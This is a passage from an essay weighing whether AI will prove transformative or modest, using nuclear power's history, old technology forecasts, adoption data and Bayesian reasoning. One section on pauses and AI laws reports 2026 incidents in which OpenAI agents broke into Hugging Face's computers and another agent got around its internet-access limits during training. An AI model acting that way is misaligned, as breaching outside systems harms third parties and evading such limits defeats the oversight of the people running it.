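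The loop of AI improving AI should eventually speed up progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress is fast but has not clearly accelerated. AI may already be contributing a great deal, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Testing that explanation would require measuring the difficulty, as would testing the similar defence of the internet.

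## Limits set by rules, opposition and slow adoption, and whether AI shares them

A technology can work well and keep improving, yet stay small because people restrict it or take decades to reorganise around it. Bans have limited GM crops in much of the world. Nuclear power is the better-known example, and Aaronson and Barak chose it for their fizzle scenario. It faced public opposition, rising costs and weak demand at roughly the same time, so people still argue about which did the most damage, and their answers lead to different expectations for AI.

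### What people expected of nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same speech he predicted an end to famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. Nuclear power therefore meets the analogy's first condition, as do GM crops and superconductors.

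Later forecasts gave figures for nuclear capacity, the most power that all the reactors could produce at once, in gigawatts (GW). One large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), collected forecasts of how much capacity the United States would have in 1980.

| Year of the forecast | 1962 | 1966 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
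|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected US capacity in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 95 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

The country actually had about 52 GW in 1980. The 1962 forecast came closest, and forecasts became less accurate over the next nine years even as 1980 approached.

The forecasts for 2000 were much further off. The table compares them with the world total for 2002, from Nuclear Engineering International, and the American total for 2003, from Bodanski (2004), in *Nuclear Power Development*.

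| | Forecast for 2000 (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| World, IAEA in 1974–75 | 3,600 | 361 |
| World, IAEA in 1980 | 1,030 to 1,650 | 361 |
| United States, Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 | 850 to 1,400 | 98 |

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*. By 2025 it had fallen to 9 percent. Reactors produced more electricity that year than ever before, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), but other sources of power had grown faster.

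### Why the forecasts failed

Nuclear power's first setbacks came before the accidents most often blamed for its troubles. When the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American forecasts for nuclear power had been falling for years. The trade article *What happened to the nuclear plant program in 1975* had reported continuing postponements and cancellations and rapidly growing costs. Accidents did matter later, and world nuclear output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012 after the disaster at Fukushima in Japan.

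A large part of the error had little to do with reactors. In the early 1970s forecasters assumed that electricity use would keep growing by 7 or 8 percent a year, which doubles it about every ten years. Goodman and Krymm expected their 3,600 GW to be close to 40 percent of the world's generating capacity, so they must have expected a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was around 3,500 GW. Their tenfold error therefore splits into two parts:

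9,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 2.6 for total capacity

40% ÷ 10% ≈ 4 for the nuclear share

Even if nuclear power had reached its full 40 percent, it would have supplied only 1,400 GW. A 1989 IAEA article also attributed cancelled and delayed plants to slower growth in electricity use. Energy forecasters outside the nuclear industry overestimated demand too. In a comparison published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, several models from the early 1970s all greatly overestimated US energy use in 2000.

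The fourfold error in the nuclear share is harder to explain, because regulation and construction costs are entangled. When a regulator changes a safety rule halfway through construction, engineers have to redesign the plant while the owner pays interest on an unfinished building. Supporters of nuclear power attribute this expense to regulation, while critics consider it part of the true price of a safe reactor. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers made up more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. But some of the supervision probably existed to satisfy regulators, so these results don't settle the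 argument.

Goodman and Krymm had foreseen much of this. They calculated that fuel for a reactor would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil, a saving that would repay the extra construction cost within three or four years. They wrote that, on economics alone, almost every large new power station from 1980 should be nuclear. They then listed obstacles they could not quantify, including licensing, public attitudes and finance, but still forecast 3,600 GW. The respondent in the 2023 discussion made a similar calculation for AI, comparing its value per dollar with an educated worker's. Nuclear power shows that actual use can fall far below what such a calculation implies.

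### What the most willing country gained

France shows how far nuclear power could expand with steady political support. Its state utility, EDF, abandoned no reactor orders while other countries were cutting their programmes, according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. EDF even built too much. A 1973 forecast put French electricity use in 2000 at 750 terawatt-hours, but actual use was 430.

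France now gets around 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear reactors, so it burns less imported fuel and emits much less carbon than it otherwise would. But French households still pay for metered electricity. Daily life in France is much like daily life in Germany, which has closed all its reactors, because electricity from a reactor has the same uses as electricity from a gas plant.

The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, estimates that reactors avoid 1.25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year compared with gas plants. At an illustrative price of $100 a tonne, that is worth $125 billion, or about 0.1 percent of world GDP. Replacing every fossil-fuelled power station with reactors might raise the benefit to something like 1 percent. Opposition to nuclear power may therefore have cost the world a great deal, especially if climate damage turns out to be worse than that price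 implies. But the future Strauss described would not have arrived even without that opposition, because cheap, clean electricity would not have ended famine or lengthened lives by much.

### A limit that people can lift

The effect of choosing to limit a technology varies by country. Over two decades, companies started up 104 nuclear reactors and closed 101, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). China started up 51 of the new reactors, while the rest of the world started up 53 and closed almost twice as many. Italy, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan have closed all their reactors, while nine of the eleven reactors that began construction in 2025 were Chinese.

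People can also change their minds about a technology. Japan has been restarting reactors it shut after Fukushima, which helped world nuclear output reach a record in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026). AI is now one of the reasons for building more reactors. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to efforts to speed up nuclear licensing for the sake of AI, including by using generative AI.

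Lifting a limit doesn't quickly undo its effects, though. Of the reactors that joined the grid in 2025, one in China had taken 62 months to build and one in India 163. The World Nuclear Association calculates that tripling nuclear capacity by 2050 would require companies to begin about six times as many reactors a year by the mid-2030s. The association suggests in *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) that the world could have 1,457 GW by 2050. Even this optimistic figure from an industry group is only two-fifths of what the IAEA expected by 2000.

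### Pauses and laws for AI

AI companies sometimes hold back their own systems, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, another agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also dropped plans to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

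So far this looks little like the history of nuclear power. OpenAI imposed these pauses on itself and can end them when it likes, and the first lasted weeks, whereas Japan's reactors stood idle for years. Customers could also keep using the models already on sale, so a pause at the frontier delays new abilities but leaves most existing uses unaffected.

New AI rules have been fairly light, and none of the following stops a company from building a more capable model. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls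 and outside auditors.

Local governments have more power over data centres, which need land, water and electricity. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter conditions on energy use. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin for several years. Companies can usually build elsewhere, so these refusals have not yet stopped the overall expansion, though they would matter more if many places refused at once.

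Public opinion could allow tougher rules on AI. Half of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. But many worried people use AI anyway, and worry alone doesn't produce a ban. Opposition to nuclear power became effective when people had a particular reactor to fight through hearings and courts. Opponents of AI have a similar target in data centres, but mostly not in chatbots.

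### Nuclear power or nuclear weapons?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that accidents with ordinary, non-military uses of AI are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons, a common analogy for AI. In their view, states raced to build nuclear weapons despite the danger because weapons are meant to harm an enemy, so each state gains by having more. They argue that there was no such race to build reactors, and that the backlash against them badly damaged the industry, because a reactor accident harms people living nearby, who can vote, sue and protest. They expect careless uses of AI to produce a similar reaction, which gives companies a reason to be careful.

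The argument works well for a hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool, since the hospital's own patients suffer and the hospital bears the consequences. It works less well when the harm falls on strangers, such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer in the test that went wrong. A developer in one country can also harm people in another, who have no vote over it. OpenAI did react to the attack, which is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, but it reacted as much to the discovery that its agents were out of control as to local anger.

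Competition could also weaken a backlash. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell short, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Governments face the same competitive pressure. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the United States and its allies must keep control of AI's direction and must not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up.

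Germany and Italy could give up nuclear power largely because they had other ways to make electricity. European governments could likewise refuse GM crops because their farmers already grew plenty of food. In general, opposition wins more easily when a country loses little by giving up the technology. If AI turns out to be only slightly better than what it replaces, voters could restrict it and lose little, and its impact would be modest both because the improvement was small and because its use was restricted. If AI makes a country's firms or armies much more effective, a country that restricts it will give up an advantage that Germany did not give up by closing its reactors.

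AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes another objection to any nuclear comparison, that AI is a general-purpose technology and much harder to contain. Once a developer has published a model, anyone with suitable computers can copy it, which is not possible with a reactor. A worldwide limit on AI would therefore need more cooperation than the separate national decisions that restrained nuclear power. Control over data centres and advanced chips would make such a limit easier to achieve, since few companies own the data centres or make the chips.

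### Slow adoption

AI could also spread slowly without any opposition, which is the main argument of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that methods (such as a new language model), the applications that use them, and the adoption of those applications advance at different speeds. The stages in the table come from Narayanan's World Bank talk, which has the same title.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
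|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI editor for programmers | Making a capable model reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to suit each person | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers need experience from real use. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars took around two decades because engineers had to test each version on real roads before they could improve it. Laboratory results can also mislead. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection,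 did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI has spread unusually fast. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours were spent using it. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI made people a quarter more productive while they were using it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users tried its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. They also cite a survey of doctors in which the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

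Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and more recent ones for firms show steady growth from a fairly low level. The share of American firms that reported using AI, in answer to the same US Census Bureau question, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

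If the Census figure kept rising by six percentage points a year, every American firm would be using AI by about 2039. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, though, and a firm that uses AI once a fortnight counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI. Factories took decades to reorganise after electricity became available. If reorganising around AI also takes a few decades, it would still be well advanced by 2053, the year in Lalartu's comment.

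Slow adoption is much stronger evidence for a late impact than for a small one, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point. They compare AI with electricity, expect its effects to be profound, and reject the idea that it will become a niche technology like cryptocurrency. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will eventually take over much of what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word to describe how a technology spreads, through firms and institutions that people control, and they include electricity and the internet among their normal technologies.

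Other critics dispute the prediction of slow adoption. Newman suggests two replies that people who expect fast change could give. Earlier technologies forced firms to reorganise, but a sufficiently flexible AI might fit into an existing job as a new employee does. A few bold firms might also adopt AI quickly and take customers from cautious ones, as Uber did from taxi companies. The steady Census figures show little sign of either so far, but they describe firms using the AI of 2025 and 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also points out that AI's effects may be gradual at first and then speed up.

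One of Narayanan and Kapoor's testable predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests, so the prediction hasn't quite failed, but their view would not lead one to expect this result. The result is evidence about what AI can do more than about how quickly firms change. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis could be wrong, and they think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

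### Work that computers did not speed up

Even fast adoption might achieve little if it happened in the wrong industries. In *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado listed four industries whose main problems computers and the internet had failed to solve: housing, energy, transport and health. Local rules limit where people can build housing, and permits delay new power lines and transport projects. The cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which he blamed mostly on the health industry working badly. The Gradient puts the four industries together at over a third of American GDP. Dourado expected AI to transform the making of text, pictures and video, but media make up only about 2 percent of the world economy.

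The earlier formula for an economy of articles and buildings also shows how much these bottlenecks could matter. If AI makes 30 percent of the work ten times as productive and the rest stays the same,

output per worker = 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37 times the old level

That is a rise of 37 percent. If AI did its share of the work instantly, the rise would be only 43 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other shares.

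| Share of work that AI speeds up | Gain if ten times as productive | Gain if instant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 11% |
| 30% | 37% | 43% |
| 60% | 117% | 150% |

Most of these gains are large by the standards of technological history. Making 5 percent of work ten times faster would match the 4.7 percent ceiling that Leunig reported for American railroads. A gain of 37 percent over twenty years would add about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth. According to The Gradient, trend growth in GDP per person has never exceeded 3 percent a year in the world's leading economy, and an extra 1.6 points would probably push it above that level. AI's effect would be as small as that of MRI scanners or GM crops only if bottlenecks covered nearly all work.

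The example may overstate the gain from AI because it assumes that workers freed from the work AI speeds up can move to the slower work and produce more of it. That may be impossible in Dourado's industries. If a city allows only a thousand new homes a year, extra builders won't increase that number. The freed workers would have to make other things, which people want less than homes, so the gain would be smaller than 37 percent.

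AI could make some bottlenecks worse. The Gradient quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who pointed out that someone opposed to a building project can now produce a thousand-page objection in five minutes, and an official then has to answer it. The official could use AI too, but faster reading won't shorten a hearing or comment period that the law requires.

AI can sometimes make a rule less limiting without changing it. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI helped companies choose better candidates, so that two in ten succeeded, the trial cost per approved drug would halve, even if each trial remained as slow and expensive. AI seems unlikely to help housing in the same way, because builders lack permission to build rather than good designs.

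Another reply is that growth need not come from the industries that are stuck. Spending on computer chips is somewhat under 1 percent of world GDP. If it grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3 percent, it would pass 10 percent of GDP in about twelve years and would then add roughly three percentage points to world growth. Customers would have to keep finding uses for the chips at the same rate, and Dourado doubts that they would. He admits that as a teenager, after watching a surfing clip over a dial-up connection at about one frame a second, he wrongly decided that online video would never work. But he maintains that he would have been right to say it would add little to economic growth.

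## From a list of examples to a base rate

MRI scanners, GM crops, superconductors and nuclear power show that promising technologies can stay modest, but they don't show how often this happens. People cite these examples because the technologies stayed modest, which is known as selection on the outcome. If sixty technologies once looked transformative, a sceptic could list six disappointments whether six of the sixty had stayed modest or fifty-four had.

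Forecasters need to know what share of the technologies that looked transformative at a given date later proved modest. The best way to estimate this share is to take a list written before the outcomes were known and check what happened to every entry, including the forgotten ones.

### Famous mistakes by experts

The same problem affects a popular argument on the other side. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord warned against trusting experts who confidently call a technology impossible or distant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had made a similar argument in an essay about why advanced AI might arrive without warning. Both used the same examples. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote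 possibility", and three years later he oversaw the first one. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

A critic who re-examined these stories found them less clear than they look. Szilard had his idea in response to Rutherford's dismissal, so the timing was not a coincidence, and Rutherford may have been playing down a danger instead of giving his real opinion. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said 10 percent, and events that a good forecaster puts at 10 percent should happen one time in ten. Wright's remark is known only from his own account seven years later.

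The critic's more important objection was that Ord and Yudkowsky had probably gone looking for bad predictions, or remembered the ones that suited their argument. Anyone who searches the history of science for embarrassing predictions will find four, whether experts are right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent. Four predictions drawn at random would be much better evidence.

One reply to this was that even hand-picked examples set a minimum rate. If aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important inventions, then at least 2 percent of those inventions surprised nearly everyone. That seems right, and it helps sceptics about AI too, because six disappointments out of sixty would mean a rate of at least 10 percent. But the true rate could still be as high as 90 percent. The examples are enough to support what Ord and Yudkowsky mostly needed to show, that confident experts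 can be badly wrong, and what Lalartu needed to show, that promising technologies can stay small.

Adding more cases doesn't help without a rule for choosing them. Another writer put together timelines for contact lenses, weather forecasting, speech recognition, flying cars and other technologies, hoping to better understand how AI might develop. The writer admitted choosing them without a particular method and drew no sweeping conclusions. The collection did include one base rate, from a list with a clear rule for membership. Of 34 countries that had tried to get nuclear weapons, 9 had succeeded, or about a quarter.

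### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list is useful because they could not have known how any of the entries would turn out.

Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the forecasts on a five-point scale. The top two grades were "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and "Okay", for a good one that had. The others were "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent met that standard.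 The experts gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. It isn't clear how literally to take this, but Muehlhauser points to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five, or chances of between 17 and 83 percent. If they thought the main hundred were likelier than that, they must have given each one a chance above 83 percent. The gap between that figure and the actual 45 percent is a good reason to discount expert enthusiasm, at least from professional forecasters.

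Muehlhauser, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, considered Albright's method sound enough that he didn't regrade the forecasts. But he pointed out that the 45 percent can't be compared with anything, since nobody in 1967 had asked other experts about the same hundred innovations. Some entries, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also too vague to grade reliably.

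Open Philanthropy then paid for a broader exercise, which Mullins describes in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*. Contractors took 769 forecasts from 17 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead and some about population or the economy, and found 761 clear enough to check. But the main finding of Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* was that it is difficult to learn much of value from old forecasts, partly because they were often too imprecise to judge.

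When forecasts are vague, their success rate depends heavily on who grades them. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis claimed that 127 of 147 predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil had come true or nearly so, a success rate of 86 percent. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and found a success rate of 7 percent. Luu also graded other people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, a sample he had not chosen himself, and none of those with enough clear predictions to grade did better than 10 percent. Albright's panel of eight was probably fairer than any single grader, but its members still differed greatly in how many forecasts they passed.

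Accuracy also varied by subject. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) divided the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50 percent or less in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computing already had a long record of rising capability and falling cost by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. *the future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998), by an economist, had reached a similar view of Kahn and Wiener's work. Someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more change than took place in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

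Fye (2013) later found the same pattern in a wider set of forecasts. Those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but nothing in the data explained why. This is mildly encouraging for AI, which runs on chips that are still improving, though people disagree about whether AI should be classed with computers.

### Entries on the hype cycle

The research firm Gartner has published lists of new technologies every year since 1995. It places each technology on a curve called the hype cycle, which begins with a possible breakthrough, when Gartner says there is often no usable product. Publicity then raises interest to a "peak of inflated expectations", and disappointment lowers it to a "trough of disillusionment". After that, the technology is supposed to come gradually into everyday use.

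In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany could find no review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, so he wrote one. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints the beginning. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, a way of organising software that is now commonplace; "emergent computing", which has vanished; and speech recognition, which seemed almost ready but took decades longer. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". According to a blog summary, *Worth Reading* (2020), he concluded that many technologies die, and that nobody noticed some major ones even as they were becoming mainstream.

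*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work with rough estimates. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement to disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disappointment do not come back.

People can easily misread the second figure as the share of all hyped technologies that fail. If both estimates describe the same technologies, then the fifth that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover from the trough, so

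share that enters the trough = 20% ÷ 40% = 50%

About half of the entries would then fall into the trough, with 20 percent of all entries recovering and 30 percent staying there. Of the half that never entered the trough, some spread without a slump, as cloud computing did, and others presumably faded, but The Economist didn't say how many did each. The share of all entries that never reached wide use could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent.

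Even that range depends on Gartner's opinion of where each technology stood. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it was hard to say much definitively from such "vibe-based data". A technology in the trough at the time of the count may also recover later.

The entries also differ in kind. In September 2026, Gartner's Japanese branch published a chart of 31 cloud and AI technologies, with five at the peak of inflated expectations, according to ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期”* (2026). Three of those five were frontier AI, AI agents and AI that acts in the physical world. Another was the "forward deployed engineer", which is a job. A base rate that counts all these entries equally is a poor guide to frontier AI.

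### Technology Review's breakthroughs

The magazine MIT Technology Review has published the closest thing to a list of technologies that looked transformative. In 2001, and every year from 2003, its editors consulted experts and picked ten technologies that they expected to have a "profound impact on the economy and on how we live and work". In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked up annual sales, mostly for 2015, for the forty technologies picked from 2001 to 2005.

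| Annual sales | Number of picks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 3 | Biometrics, power grid control |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 8 | Natural language processing, synthetic biology |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 | Brain-machine interfaces, personal genomics |
| Under $100 million | 14 | Nanowires, injectable tissue engineering |
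| Too vague to grade | 7 | Mechatronics, universal translation |

Funk could grade 33 of the forty, and only four of those, or 12 percent, had sales above $10 billion. (He writes at one point that only one pick passed $10 billion, but his own figures show four.) He tried to be generous. For example, when he found few sales figures for "data mining", he searched for the broader term "big data".

Even if we treat the 33 picks as a random sample of promising technologies, 4 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 27 percent. They aren't a random sample, since the editors relied heavily on university researchers. Funk thought this explained the poor results, because many picks sounded more like research fields than products. He noted that all four successes had depended on rapid improvements in chips or the internet, which fits Albright's explanation for why forecasts about computing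 were better.

Funk may also have counted too early. The picks from 2001 had somewhat larger markets than the later ones. Funk replied that a forecast is not much use if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true. That standard is fair for an investor, but it doesn't settle how large a technology will eventually become. Natural language processing, a pick from 2001, had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk checked. Today's language models grew out of that field, and by mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $105 billion a year.

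Funk also named eight technologies that the magazine had missed, including smartphones, with sales of $400 billion in 2015, and cloud computing, with $175 billion. He found them by searching the business press for successes, which is again selection on the outcome. Nobody counted the technologies that the editors left out and that later failed, so his comparison can't show whether the editors chose better or worse than chance.

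A broad label can distort the count in the opposite direction. *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Funk, 2019) contrasts the US National Science Foundation's 2001 forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015 with sales of less than $5 billion for graphene and carbon nanotubes. The forecast was surely far too high, but it covered the whole field, while the sales figure covers only its two most famous materials.

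### Coming true and changing society

Only 10 percent of Technology Review's picks had succeeded, compared with more than 40 percent of Kahn and Wiener's, so Funk considered the magazine's record much worse. But the two figures measure different things, because Albright's panel asked whether an innovation had happened, while Funk asked whether it had large sales. Someone forecasting AI's long-run impact wants to know whether a technology changed society, which is a harder test than either.

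| | Came true | Sales above $10 billion a year | Changed society broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hibernation | No | No | No |
| MRI scanners | Yes | No | No |
| GM crops | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smartphones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A panel like Albright's would have counted MRI scanners as a success, and GM crops, with $21.8 billion in seed sales, would have passed Funk's test. Both are on Lalartu's list of technologies that stayed near the lower end. So the share of technologies that transformed society must be lower than both the 45 percent and the 10 percent.

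It is hard to say how much lower. Of the magazine's 33 gradable picks, only data mining had sales above $100 billion in 2015, and some people would hesitate to rank even that with electricity. If it counts, the share is 3 percent. Nobody seems to have graded Kahn and Wiener's list by this standard. Its business computers and cheap worldwide communication would certainly pass, but satellite television probably wouldn't.

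Many of the other technologies had almost no impact, so these low figures don't show that their impact was modest in Lalartu's sense. Human hibernation never arrived, and fourteen of the magazine's picks sold less than $100 million a year. AI already has hundreds of millions of users, so technologies that never found a market are not very relevant to it. If we count only the twelve picks with sales of at least $1 billion, the share above $10 billion rises from 12 to 33 percent, and the share above $100 billion from 3 to 8 percent.

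The lists also differ in how much people expected of the technologies. Kahn and Wiener predicted that innovations would occur, not that each would transform society. Technology Review did claim something close to that, but it had to pick ten technologies every year, and its 2005 picks included viruses that infect mobile phones. Few people can have expected those to matter as much as nuclear power was supposed to in 1954. A better class would include only technologies that many informed people, not just one magazine's editors, expected to change society. That class would probably be much smaller, and nobody has published a full count of it.

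### Adding evidence about AI

The Economist suggested in 2024 that, for anyone who must turn to history for a sense of AI's future, "easy come, easy go" was a better guide than the hype cycle. AI companies' revenue has grown enormously since then. A forecaster should take that into account without throwing away the base rate, and the standard method for doing so is Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the technology succeeds ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

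These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that 10 percent of technologies that look transformative go on to transform society, and that the rest have a modest effect or none. Suppose also that revenue grows very fast early on for 80 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the rest. Out of every hundred such technologies, 8 of the 10 successes and 18 of the other 90 would have fast growth. Of those 26 technologies, 8 would transform society, so a technology with fast early growth would have a 31 percent chance of doing so. That is about three times the original 10 percent, but a lesser outcome is still more likely, at 69 percent.

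In this example, fast growth is four times as likely among successes as among other technologies. The table shows how the chance of a transformation changes with that ratio and the base rate.

| Base rate of transformation | Growth twice as likely in successes | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |

With a likelihood ratio of four, raising the base rate from 3 to 30 percent changes the answer from "very probably not" to "probably". We can't tell from the lists which base rate is closer to the truth, because the share of successes depends heavily on what counts as a success and which technologies belong in the class.

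The ratio is just as uncertain. Fast early growth is not rare among technologies that stayed modest. GM soybeans, for example, spread across most American soybean fields within a few years. If such growth were nearly as common among disappointments as among successes, it would be very weak evidence of success. AI's revenue is much larger than GM seed sales ever were, which should make the ratio higher. But so few technologies have earned $100 billion a year this early that any estimate of the ratio would be a guess.

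A forecaster can also count AI's revenue twice. If success means large sales, as it did for Funk, then revenue is part of the outcome and can't also serve as evidence for it. If the base rate comes from a class that includes only technologies with fast-growing revenue, it already reflects that growth, so raising the forecast because AI's revenue is growing fast would count the growth again.

Further evidence adds less when it overlaps with evidence already counted. AI companies are also investing heavily. Suppose that heavy investment, like revenue growth, is four times as likely in successes as in failures. If the two were independent, the combined ratio would be 4 × 4 = 16, and a base rate of 10 percent would become 64 percent. But companies invest largely because revenue is growing, so the investment adds much less. If it adds nothing, the estimate stays at the 31 percent from revenue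 growth alone.

Some evidence points the other way. McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had not risen in a year, even though large firms were using it more. If such a result were half as likely for a technology that will transform society as for one that won't, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2 and the chance of a transformation from 31 to 18 percent. A forecaster who counts only the revenue or only the profits is choosing evidence to fit a conclusion, as Ord, Yudkowsky and the sceptics may have done with their cases.

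## Technologies judged disappointing too early

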